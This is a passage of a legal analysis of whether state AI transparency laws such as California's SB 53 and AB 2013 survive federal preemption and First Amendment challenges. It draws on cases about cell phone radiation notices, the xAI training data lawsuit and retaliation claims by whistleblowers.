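Friedland was probably right about how most people would read the notice, because it begins and ends with safety and leaves out the FCC's view that exceeding the limit is not necessarily dangerous. A sentence about the safety margin would have answered much of her objection, but it would also have given buyers less reason to move their phones away from their bodies.

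San Francisco had already lost a case over a more alarming message. According to Wiley Rein (2011), the law firm that represented CTIA, a federal judge blocked the city's phone warnings in 2011 because they gave the untrue and misleading impression that phones were dangerous and had escaped regulation.

### The 2019 decision on preemption

CTIA did not argue on appeal that federal law had taken over the whole field of phone radiation. Communications law generally leaves the states a role, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) explains. Berkeley therefore did not have to show that it had acted for a reason other than safety, as New York had to at Indian Point.

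CTIA relied on conflict preemption instead, arguing that the notice was an obstacle to federal policy because it required more disclosure than the FCC did. The Ninth Circuit thought this argument was unlikely to succeed. The FCC already required manufacturers to tell users about minimum distances, and Berkeley's notice only alerted buyers to that information and referred them to the manual for details. In the court's view, the ordinance "complements and reinforces" federal policy.

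But the judges were ruling on whether to block the notice while the lawsuit continued, so they only had to decide whether Chen had reasonably concluded that CTIA would probably lose. Their reasoning on preemption also depended on what the FCC wanted, which in 2019 they had to infer from the agency's existing rules and guidance.

### The FCC's letter and the 2020 ruling

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 9, 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA* (2019). In an order that same month, the FCC kept its exposure limits and reaffirmed that certified phones posed no health risk. It found that even if such a phone exposed someone to more radiation than the limit allows, the amount would be well below dangerous levels.

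In June 2020 the Justice Department sent Chen a statement supporting CTIA, with a letter from the FCC's general counsel, Thomas Johnson. The Free State Foundation (2020), a think tank that opposed the ordinance, quoted Johnson's argument that the notice wrongly suggested phones were unsafe and could therefore "overwarn" consumers and make it harder for the FCC to promote a safe and robust wireless system. Eggerton reported in *FCC to Berkeley* that the FCC considered the information on its website and in phone manuals sufficient. At a hearing in July, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor representing Berkeley, replied that the letter gave only the general counsel's views.

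Chen ruled for CTIA in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on September 17, 2020. His order, *CTIA* (2020), granted judgment on the pleadings, so CTIA won without a trial. Chen accepted that the notice might be literally true and not misleading, as the Ninth Circuit had indicated, but he thought a true notice could still overwarn, according to Courthouse News. The FCC has to balance public safety against the growth of the phone network, and he concluded that it could properly regard this notice, as worded, as an obstacle to that balance. He did not decide the speech claim because he no longer needed to.

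The ruling required Berkeley to end the notice, according to the trade publication Wireless Estimator (*After five-year legal battle, Berkeley must end extra radiation warning requirement*). The Ninth Circuit's interpretation of *Zauderer* still matters for later speech cases in California, but a state should not cite the 2019 decision as proof that such a notice survives preemption.

Chen seems right in his main point that a government can mislead people, or frighten them away from a useful product, by choosing which true facts to emphasize. His deference to the FCC is more debatable. Courts do not have to accept an agency's opinion that federal law preempts a state law, but they can give weight to its explanation of how the state law would affect a federal program, depending on how thorough, consistent and persuasive the explanation is. The FCC had not asked for public comments on Berkeley's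 notice before Johnson wrote his letter, and the agency also wanted users to know about minimum distances. The FCC could fairly answer that a line in a manual and a poster at the sales counter affect buyers differently.

In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the FCC had not adequately explained in its 2019 order why its limits protected people from harms other than cancer. The court told the agency to provide an explanation but left the limits in force, so the decision did not restore Berkeley's notice.

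OSHA's statement about local building codes helped New York City in the crane case, while the FCC's letter hurt Berkeley's case. A federal AI agency's opinion could likewise decide whether a state notice survives if Congress has not settled the matter. A new administration could change that opinion, but courts would then have reason to give the revised opinion less weight.

### Consumer lawsuits over phones that met the limit

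Phone buyers had earlier sued under state consumer law and run into a similar problem. Francis Farina sued phone makers and sellers on behalf of Pennsylvania buyers who had not become ill. He claimed the companies had wrongly marketed phones as safe to use without a headset, and he wanted them to supply headsets.

Farina said that he was challenging only false and misleading statements, not the FCC's limit. Judge Anthony Scirica rejected this description in *Farina v. Nokia, Inc.* (2010). Because the phones met the federal limit, Farina would have to prove that phones within the limit were unsafe in order to show that the companies had lied about safety. A jury that agreed with him would be overruling the FCC.

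Scirica found that federal law did not preempt the whole field, partly because the federal communications statutes contain savings clauses. He instead based his decision on conflict preemption. A stronger phone signal reaches farther but exposes the user to more radiation, so the FCC had to weigh safety against coverage and cost. If each state's juries could demand more safety, they could upset that balance. As in *Geier*, the savings clauses did not prevent this kind of preemption.

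Another appeals court had disagreed in *Pinney v. Nokia* (2005). It could not see how a headset requirement would harm the national phone network. That is a reasonable objection to the result, since a headset lets the user move the phone away from her head without weakening its signal. Scirica answered that a jury would be deciding that the phones were unsafe, rather than ordering headsets, and that companies might respond by reducing emissions.

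Scirica also had to distinguish *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an inadequate drug label that federal regulators had approved. He reasoned that drug labels and state lawsuits over them both serve safety, so a stricter state rule adds protection without upsetting a balance. If Congress wrote an AI statute only to prevent catastrophes, a state could use the same argument to defend an extra warning. The argument would be harder to make under the July FRONTIER Act bill, which defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's benefits against its dangers.

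In *Cohen v. Apple* (2022), iPhone buyers sued under state injury and consumer fraud laws, alleging that their phones emitted too much radiation and that Apple had misled them. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Apple, holding that the FCC's limits preempt state claims that would make a company liable for radiation below those limits. The FCC had supported Apple in that case too.

Some consumer claims about radiation can survive preemption. In *Murray v. Motorola* (2009), the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District of Columbia's local appeals court, held that federal law preempted claims that phones within the FCC's limit had injured people. It let claims proceed if the phones had exceeded the limit, along with some claims under the District's consumer protection law. Under that law, the plaintiffs alleged that companies had falsely told buyers that research showed absolutely no risk, and had not told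 them how to reduce their exposure. The court let these claims proceed partly because the FCC had acknowledged that science had not ruled out all risk. Scirica thought Farina's claims were different because the companies Farina sued had said only that their phones met the FCC's guidelines and were free from defects.

### When a notice second-guesses the federal standard

The phone cases suggest asking whether everything in a notice or consumer claim could be true if the federal safety limit is adequate. Farina's claim could not be, but the plaintiffs in *Murray* could still be right that companies had exaggerated the evidence. Berkeley's sentence to parents about a greater risk to children came close to Farina's claim, because the federal limit did not separately address that risk.

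The three remaining sentences pass this test if read literally. A person can exceed a cautious guideline without being in danger, so the notice did not necessarily mean that the guideline was too weak. The difficulty was what buyers would infer. The Ninth Circuit majority thought Berkeley was repeating federal advice, while the FCC thought the city was telling people that certified phones were unsafe. A notice that only points to federal information therefore has a better chance of surviving, but its wording and the agency's reaction still matter.

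### Two possible AI notices

Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to file a public safety framework with a federal agency, and the agency had to approve the safeguards before a model's release. Suppose also that Congress wrote no preemption clause, and that courts looked for conflicts and did not find that federal law had taken over the whole field. California might then consider two notices for customers buying an AI subscription:

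- **A link.** The seller would tell customers that federal law requires the developer to file a safety framework, and would link to it.
- **A risk finding.** The seller would tell customers that California has found that the model poses a serious risk of helping someone build a biological weapon.

The link would probably survive preemption. It would repeat a fact about federal law and leave the details to a document the federal agency already had. It would also be milder than Berkeley's notice, because it would not tell customers that normal use might exceed a federal guideline. The agency could still object that a safety notice at checkout frightens people, but that argument would be much weaker than the FCC's. California could weaken it further by using neutral wording and letting sellers add that the model had federal approval.

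In a free speech challenge, the link would easily count as factual, but California could have trouble justifying its purpose. A phone buyer who reads about minimum distances can move her phone, but someone who subscribes to an AI model to plan meals cannot reduce the chance of a bioweapons attack by reading the developer's framework. The subscriber could choose a more careful company, and a hospital or bank might do so, but California would need to explain why the link does more than satisfy curiosity. AI developers have begun to bring speech challenges to disclosure laws, including California's training data law.

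The risk finding would be much harder to defend. The federal agency would have decided that the model's safeguards were good enough, and California would be requiring the seller to tell customers they were not. Like Farina's claim, the notice could be correct only if the federal decision was wrong or incomplete. Calling the notice consumer information would not change this. The seller would also argue that a disputed prediction about a bioweapon is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and San Francisco's loss in 2011 would support that argument.

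California would have a better case if federal law only required developers to file frameworks and no federal official judged whether the risk was acceptable. The state's finding would then not contradict a federal safety level, although a developer could still argue that Congress had deliberately chosen disclosure over official warnings. The speech problem would remain, but the state could reduce it by replacing its prediction with a test result, such as how often the model correctly answered a set of dangerous questions. However, too much detail in the notice might help people misuse the model.

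A preemption clause could change these answers. Under the July FRONTIER Act bill, a requirement that developers deliver the risk finding would probably fall under risk transparency, a subject the bill closes to states. A developer might argue that the link requirement does too, but California could reply that linking to an already public document adds no new substantive obligation. California would have a stronger argument if every company that sold AI subscriptions had to provide the link, because the bill protects state rules on deployment.

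Even if it survived, the link would achieve only a little of what SB 53 does. Customers who had never heard of frontier AI frameworks might read one, and journalists could find them more easily. But like the hypothetical duty to publish a federal safety plan discussed earlier, the link would give California no control over what developers wrote or whether they followed it.

The state could also publish its own risk finding on a government website. This would avoid the speech problem, because no company would have to repeat the state's opinion, and it would be harder to challenge as preempted, because it would impose no duty on anyone. But California would need good evidence about the model. SB 53 now provides some through confidential risk summaries and incident reports, which a notice law would not replace.

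## California's training data law: consumer information about AI models

Berkeley lost because the FCC thought the city's notice cast doubt on a federal safety limit. California already has an AI disclosure law, AB 2013, that contains no warning. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to describe their training data, so that users can decide how far to trust the AI. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in federal court, mainly on free speech grounds, and the outcome could also affect SB 53.

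### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) a year before SB 53. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians. *Civil Code section 3111* applies this requirement to systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022, including free ones.

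According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a developer is any person, company or government agency that builds or substantially modifies such a system for public use. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. The law could therefore cover a start-up that retrains someone else's model and offers the result to the public.

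The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of its datasets that addresses twelve topics:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data
- **Contents:** the number and types of data points, and whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- **Use:** how the datasets serve the system's purpose, when the developer first used them, how and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training

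The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and military or national security systems that only federal bodies can use. It has no penalty section of its own. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to enforce it, according to Popular AI.

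Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, said consumers could use the summaries to decide whether they had confidence in a system, compare it with others, or guard against its shortcomings. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed in support of California, quotes this explanation from the Assembly's analysis. Legislative committees also mentioned bias, false answers, privacy, copyright and sexual images of children in scraped datasets. These harms fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

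| | AB 2013 | SB 53's framework duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Anyone who offers generative AI to Californians, with three exemptions | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Subject | The data behind a product | How a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Not covered | Covered |
| Duty to follow what the company publishes | None | Yes |
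| Enforcement | Probably the Unfair Competition Law | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

AB 2013 applies only to AI products that Californians can use, so it covers a small company's image generator but not a far more capable model that a laboratory keeps internal. If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety without a preemption clause, California could therefore defend AB 2013 much more easily than SB 53. AB 2013's legislative record is also mostly about users, and a company can comply without changing how it trains, secures or releases its models.

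However, it would do very little of what SB 53 does. A training data summary does not reveal when a company would refuse to release a dangerous model. The summaries published so far also lack detail. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and information from users. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on her drawings might learn where to start looking, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

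### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary of its training data the next day. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

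xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, he accepted that xAI had the right to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had described trade secrets in the AI industry generally and had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bernal also doubted that the word "dataset" was too vague, since xAI had used it with ease throughout its complaint.

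The speech claim was the closest of the three. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that makes a company disclose information directly to the public normally gets strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can. The main exception is for commercial speech, and Bernal decided that the summaries probably qualified because they help people choose among competing AI models.

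xAI argued that California really wanted to influence what models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the passage about bias that xAI relied on came from a labor group supporting the bill and that nothing in the statute tried to control a model's output. He offered the example of someone who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data before relying on its answers. There is nothing political about that question, he wrote in the order, which appears at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

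Courts apply one of two tests to laws that regulate commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 might satisfy the lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Ninth Circuit had used for Berkeley's notice. But the Supreme Court has mostly used that test for misleading advertising, so he chose the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which courts apply to bans on truthful advertising.

On the state's interest, he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he repeated the Ninth Circuit's caution about consumer curiosity, and added that further evidence might show the summaries have little value or that California demands too much. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win the speech claim, but to get an injunction xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

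xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18, 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the case before Bernal is on hold. AB 2013 remains in force. The panel is considering only whether to block the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 too.

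### Facts about a product and opinions about risk

California has lost several recent speech cases over laws that made companies give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), for example, the Ninth Circuit considered a law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. But a company that has to explain whether and how it moderates "misinformation" must also take a view on what misinformation is. The court held that such opinions were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting rules.

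In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and blocked a requirement that online businesses report how their services might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce that risk. It did so because a business would have to form an opinion on what is harmful to children. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes a second ruling, in March 2026, that narrowed a later injunction against the same law but dealt with other provisions, including age estimation and limits on data use.

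The Ninth Circuit clarified the distinction on November 9, 2026, when it ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. One law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California keep requiring reports on emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. It treated these reports as commercial speech, comparing them to product warnings for investors.

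The Ninth Circuit panel ruled against requiring reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, because companies would often have to estimate them and the figures had too little to do with an investor's decision. It also ruled against the second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a company writing such a report would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its strategy. The panel was divided, and WilmerHale expected the parties to seek further review in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, like Bernal's.

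AB 2013 looks much more like the emissions reports that survived. It requires a developer to disclose facts about its own product, such as whether it licensed its data and when it collected them. xAI has pointed to two items that require developers to state the "intended purpose" of the system's data and of any cleaning, but a company can explain why it removed duplicate web pages without joining a political argument.

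SB 53 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A company that reports which tests it ran and how the model scored is stating facts. But when it sets the point at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, or summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk, it is making a prediction, much as companies had to do in the climate risk reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts have also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. AI researchers disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk.

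California could reasonably reply that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and does not require it to agree that its models are dangerous. Much of a framework also describes the company's existing practices, such as how it protects model weights, and so resembles the terms of service that *X Corp.* left open to regulation. But the state defines catastrophic risk, and a company that thinks the idea is exaggerated must still write about it. The sections on security practices and test results seem fairly safe, but the risk assessments could well fail if a court followed the climate ruling closely.

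### The conflict between speech law and preemption law

Berkeley's notice survived its speech challenge because it served a safety interest. A state would want to avoid claiming a safety interest if federal law controlled AI safety. The conflict would be sharper if a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53's risk assessments, because California would then need a compelling interest. Preventing thousands of deaths from an engineered disease plainly qualifies, but helping people choose an AI subscription probably doesn't, so the state's lawyers would have good reason to argue safety first.

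In a later preemption case, a developer could quote California's free-speech brief against the state. But no federal law occupies the field today, so California has good reason to make the safety argument now and deal with any preemption problem later.

Those consequences may be modest for SB 53, because a lawyer's brief would add little to the legislators' own safety findings. They could be greater for AB 2013, because its record is mainly about consumers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the Ninth Circuit that consumer protection was enough to uphold the law, but also argued that the summaries serve public health, partly by showing whether a developer trained its model on data linked to suicidal thoughts. A supporter's argument does not bind California, but if the court upheld AB 2013 on public health grounds, the state would find it harder to say later that the law had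 nothing to do with safety.

The judges in the climate case thought California could reduce emissions in ways that restricted speech less, such as by regulating emissions directly. A state would not have the equivalent option for AI safety if federal law barred it from regulating safety directly. The state could argue that an option forbidden by federal law should not count as an alternative, but it would then come close to admitting that it was using disclosure as a substitute for safety regulation. The business groups in the climate case had also claimed that the federal Clean Air Act preempted both laws, so a state can face speech and preemption challenges in a single lawsuit.

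The conflict is only partial, because a state can have weighty interests other than safety. Courts have recognized privacy as a substantial interest, and AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. A state can also rely on preventing fraud if it has evidence. In the climate case, California argued that emissions reports would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court found that the record did not support that claim.

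Writing a disclosure law to withstand a free speech challenge mostly helps it withstand a preemption challenge too. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie those facts to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law written that way would also be easier to defend as consumer information if federal law controlled AI safety. SB 53 is harder to fix because its most valuable disclosures are often judgments about danger.

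### Whether informed purchasing is enough

California's simplest option is to argue that helping people make informed purchases is a good enough reason by itself. Bernal's ruling supports this, at least provisionally. So does *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug price reporting and recognized a substantial interest in reducing the gap between what sellers and buyers know. The drug industry's request that the Supreme Court put that decision on hold was still pending in July 2026.

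The climate ruling also treated better information for investors as a substantial interest. But California had shown that the reports served a second interest, reducing emissions, and the court credited studies in which this kind of mandatory reporting cut them by about 7% to 8%. A state that relied only on informed purchasing would have less to support its law.

This argument works only if the disclosure counts as commercial speech. Informed purchasing can be a substantial interest, which is what *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* require, but it probably isn't a compelling one, as strict scrutiny requires. California therefore has to connect the information to a purchase before it can rely on a defense that leaves out safety.

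It is difficult to show that the law helps consumers when few of them use the information. Someone who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas is unlikely to read a training data summary, and the law firm Pillsbury (2024) warned before Newsom signed the bill that customers might struggle to interpret the disclosures. California can answer that the law may help consumers even if most of them ignore it. A financial adviser may need to know whether a tool's training data included inside information, and a publisher may worry about being sued over copied text. Journalists and reviewers can also read the summaries and explain them to other people.

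These answers work for AB 2013 in principle, but less well for a summary like OpenAI's, which combines the data for many systems. A hospital choosing between two OpenAI models would learn almost nothing from that summary about how they differ. California could require more detail, but that would burden developers more and come closer to exposing real trade secrets. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect.

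A deeper problem with treating a frontier AI framework as consumer information is that subscribers can do little about the risk it describes. A safety link at checkout would have the same problem. Poor training data hurt the person who relies on a model's answers, while a biological weapon could hurt anyone, so the framework is much less relevant to the purchase than information about training data.

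Some customers care about harm to other people, and a state could reasonably want to help them. Courts have allowed country-of-origin labels on meat, although the origin may not change how the meat tastes. But a court could accept a short disclosure for these customers and still ask why they need a long framework covering ten topics. The aim of informed purchasing would probably be enough to defend AB 2013, and perhaps a summary of a developer's security record, but not all of SB 53's framework duty.

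### AB 2013 under the June and July bills

Representative Trahan's office listed AB 2013 as preempted under the June 2026 draft of the federal bill, so a consumer aim would not have helped the law. The office called the frontier safety acts "federalized" instead, and said their standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belonged at the federal level. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between "preempted" and "federalized."

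The practical difference was what would replace the state laws. The draft contained a federal framework duty, but the federal duties that Roll Call described did not include a training data summary. The law with the better consumer record would therefore have disappeared, while the main duty in the safety laws would have continued in federal form. (A separate House bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set training data rules for some of the most important models.)

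AB 2013 would be much more likely to survive preemption under the July FRONTIER Act, because that bill leaves states free to require disclosure of facts about training that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Most of the law's twelve topics are easy to defend on that test, including those about licenses and personal information.

The questions about data types and cleaning are less secure against preemption. Suppose a developer removed research on dangerous viruses so that its model could not help someone make one. If AB 2013 required the developer to publish that step and the reason for it, the disclosure would relate to catastrophic risk. A court could hold this one use of the question preempted and leave the rest of AB 2013 in force. A developer might argue more aggressively that all training data relate to catastrophic risk because they affect what a model can do. A court would probably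 reject that reading because it would leave the limit in the bill with almost no effect.

The bill's exception for consumer protection laws may not protect AB 2013, since xAI could argue that a duty to document training data is a substantive obligation with respect to training. California could reply that the law only requires developers to describe their training, not change it. But AB 2013 does not need the exception if the summaries fall outside the subjects the bill closes to states. It would then survive mostly because of the information it covers, whatever the legislature's reasons were.

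That also limits how far California could use the law to recover what it lost from SB 53. Because the twelve topics are not a complete list, the attorney general might argue that a proper summary must explain how a developer filtered out dangerous biology or hacking material. That demand would turn part of AB 2013 into a disclosure about catastrophic risk, which the July bill forbids, and make Judge Forrest's question about the limits of the state's power much harder to answer.

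## California's whistleblower rules: frontier AI duties in the Labor Code

Of SB 53's provisions, the whistleblower rules have the best claim to an aim other than safety. They concern how a company treats its workers, which states have long regulated, and the act puts them in California's Labor Code. Their aim does not depend on helping customers, whereas a training data summary counts as consumer information only if it helps someone choose a product. But federal courts have reached opposite results on retaliation claims by a nuclear worker and a flight engineer, and much of the difference comes from what a jury would have had to decide in each case.

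### Who can report, and what

The new protection applies to "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the institute where Bullock works, notes that this could mean only a company's safety team or could include anyone who works on information security. The rules do not protect contractors. Legislators removed them in the final amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior.

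A covered employee can report that the company has violated SB 53's framework, transparency or incident rules. She can also report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she does not have to be right. She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to look into the problem, but the law does not list journalists.

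The Labor Code definitions are slightly wider than those in the rest of the act. They cover any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including one below the act's computing threshold, and thefts of model weights that cause only property loss. But the 50-person threshold for a catastrophic risk still applies. As LawAI points out, an employee who foresaw 49 deaths would seem not to meet it.

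A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. It must tell covered employees about these rights. If an employee sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up.

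An employee who wins her lawsuit can recover her attorney's fees. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine the company up to $10,000. LawAI considers that far too little to deter a large developer, though damages from the employee's lawsuit could cost the company more.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report the same dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom the employee accused in the report.

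The ban on retaliation is an ordinary employment right. It governs how a company treats a worker who has spoken up, and it would make sense in other industries too. The anonymous reporting channel is harder to classify. It protects workers, because a company cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify, but it also requires the company to run a system for learning about catastrophic risk. The monthly updates imply that someone investigates each report, although the act does not specify how thoroughly. The quarterly reports to directors do more to help the company manage risk than to protect the worker who complained.

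A court could therefore uphold the ban and strike down the channel. SB 53's severability clause would allow that, and an employee could still report a danger to her manager or the attorney general.

### General whistleblower laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, predates SB 53 and protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. The main new right in SB 53 is the right to report such a danger. SB 53 also made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework or for any frontier developer to hide a critical safety incident, so employees outside the covered group can now report those violations under section 1102.5.

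If federal law displaced everything in SB 53 except its whistleblower rules, employees would have no SB 53 violations left to report, because a company cannot violate a duty that no longer binds it. Their right to report a catastrophic danger would not change, because it does not depend on any other duty in the act. If Congress created federal framework and incident duties, section 1102.5 would protect employees who reported violations of those.

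New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but workers there may not need one as much. According to LawAI, New York's general law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. California could extend section 1102.5 in the same way, which would give chemical engineers and AI researchers the same protection.

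This redesign would strengthen SB 53, whereas most of those considered so far would have weakened it. Every employee of an AI company, not only the safety staff, could report a danger without having to estimate whether it might kill 50 people. The July FRONTIER Act bill would also expressly protect such a law as generally applicable. However, general wording might not be enough if federal law implicitly occupies the field of safety regulation. The flight engineer who lost his case had sued under section 1102.5, which is also generally worded.

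### *English v. General Electric*

Vera English was a laboratory technician at a General Electric (GE) nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. In 1984 she complained to GE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that her coworkers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. She once deliberately left a table uncleaned after an earlier shift had contaminated it with uranium. She marked the spots with red tape and showed them to her supervisor a few days later, still uncleaned. GE accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work, and eventually ended her employment.

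Federal law already prohibited retaliation against nuclear whistleblowers. English complained to the Labor Department, and an administrative judge agreed with her, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed the complaint because she had missed a 30-day deadline. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that GE had removed her from the laboratory under guard, put her under constant surveillance, called her paranoid and isolated her from coworkers even at lunch.

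In *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), GE argued that English's claim fell within the federal field of nuclear safety. A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and let her sue. Justice Blackmun wrote that safety concerns had clearly not motivated the state's law on emotional distress, so the claim passed the purpose test.

On the effect test, Blackmun accepted that if retaliation became more expensive, companies would have to deal with complaints in other ways, perhaps by changing their safety policies. But he thought this effect was neither direct nor substantial enough for preemption. Minimum wage laws also affect how a nuclear plant spends its money, and nobody thinks federal law displaces them there. The Court had also allowed state juries to award punitive damages for plutonium contamination in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Such awards affect safety decisions more directly than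 a retaliation claim does, so it would have been odd to bar only the retaliation claim.

GE also relied on the federal whistleblower section, which it saw as part of nuclear safety regulation. Blackmun replied that the section mainly protected employees, and noted that Congress had put the Labor Department, not the NRC, in charge of it. If GE were right, a state could not prosecute an employer who hired thugs to assault a whistleblower at work. English's state-law claim also did not conflict with the federal remedy just because it offered punitive damages and a longer time to sue. The federal government had supported English, arguing in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out retaliation suits.

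A jury would have had to decide how GE treated English, whether that treatment was outrageous, and how much it harmed her. It would have heard about the spills but would not have had to decide how clean a nuclear laboratory must be. The most technical question was probably whether English herself had broken a safety rule by leaving the table, and the administrative judge had found that she had not done so deliberately.

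*English* is good authority for California, but the case differs from one under SB 53. English sued under emotional distress law, which applies to everyone and has no connection to safety, while SB 53's whistleblower chapter has "Catastrophic Risks" in its title. She also claimed wrongful discharge, which is closer to what an SB 53 plaintiff would claim, but she lost that claim under state law and did not appeal it.

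The legislative record on the purpose of the whistleblower rules is mixed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported an earlier version because AI models are complex and largely unregulated, so experts who warn of their risks need stronger protection. That reason concerns both protecting workers and obtaining their warnings, and it would be somewhat weaker if Congress began to regulate the models. California could answer that the federal nuclear section also existed to encourage safety reports, yet Blackmun described it as mainly employee protection. The comparison helps California, although he was interpreting a federal statute, not testing the purpose of a state one.

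### *Ventress v. Japan Airlines*

Martin Ventress, a flight engineer on Japan Airlines (JAL) flights, raised concerns that a captain had been medically unfit to fly in June 2001, and sent safety reports to federal agencies. He alleged that JAL responded by sending him for unnecessary psychiatric evaluations and keeping him from working. He sued under section 1102.5 and for constructive termination, claiming that JAL had in effect forced him out.

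Aviation safety is another safety field where federal preemption is implied. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), Judge McKeown held that federal law preempted both claims, which she described as little more than "backdoor challenges" to the airline's safety decisions. The airline said it had acted for legitimate business reasons, so a jury would have had to decide whether those reasons were a pretext. McKeown thought the jury could not decide that without considering whether Ventress and the captain were medically fit to fly. Federal regulators have detailed medical standards for flight crew, including mental and neurological ones, and the Federal Air Surgeon oversees who meets them.

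One objection to this reasoning is that a jury deciding whether an explanation is a pretext mainly judges the employer's honesty. It could find that JAL never believed Ventress was unfit without deciding whether he was. The case would then have looked more like *English*. But Ventress also claimed that the psychiatric evaluations were unnecessary, and a jury would have had trouble deciding that without making a medical judgment. The result is therefore easier to defend than some of the opinion's language.

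McKeown also wrote that federal law does not preempt every retaliation claim in aviation, because Congress has not taken over the industry's employment law. She left open a state remedy for someone who could show a violation of a federal safety standard, but Ventress had not identified one.

Ventress represented himself, JAL won on the written pleadings before trial, and the judges decided the appeal without oral argument. Judge Bea would not have decided the preemption question, because he thought Ventress had not appealed it. The decision still binds federal trial judges in California, but not the state's own courts.

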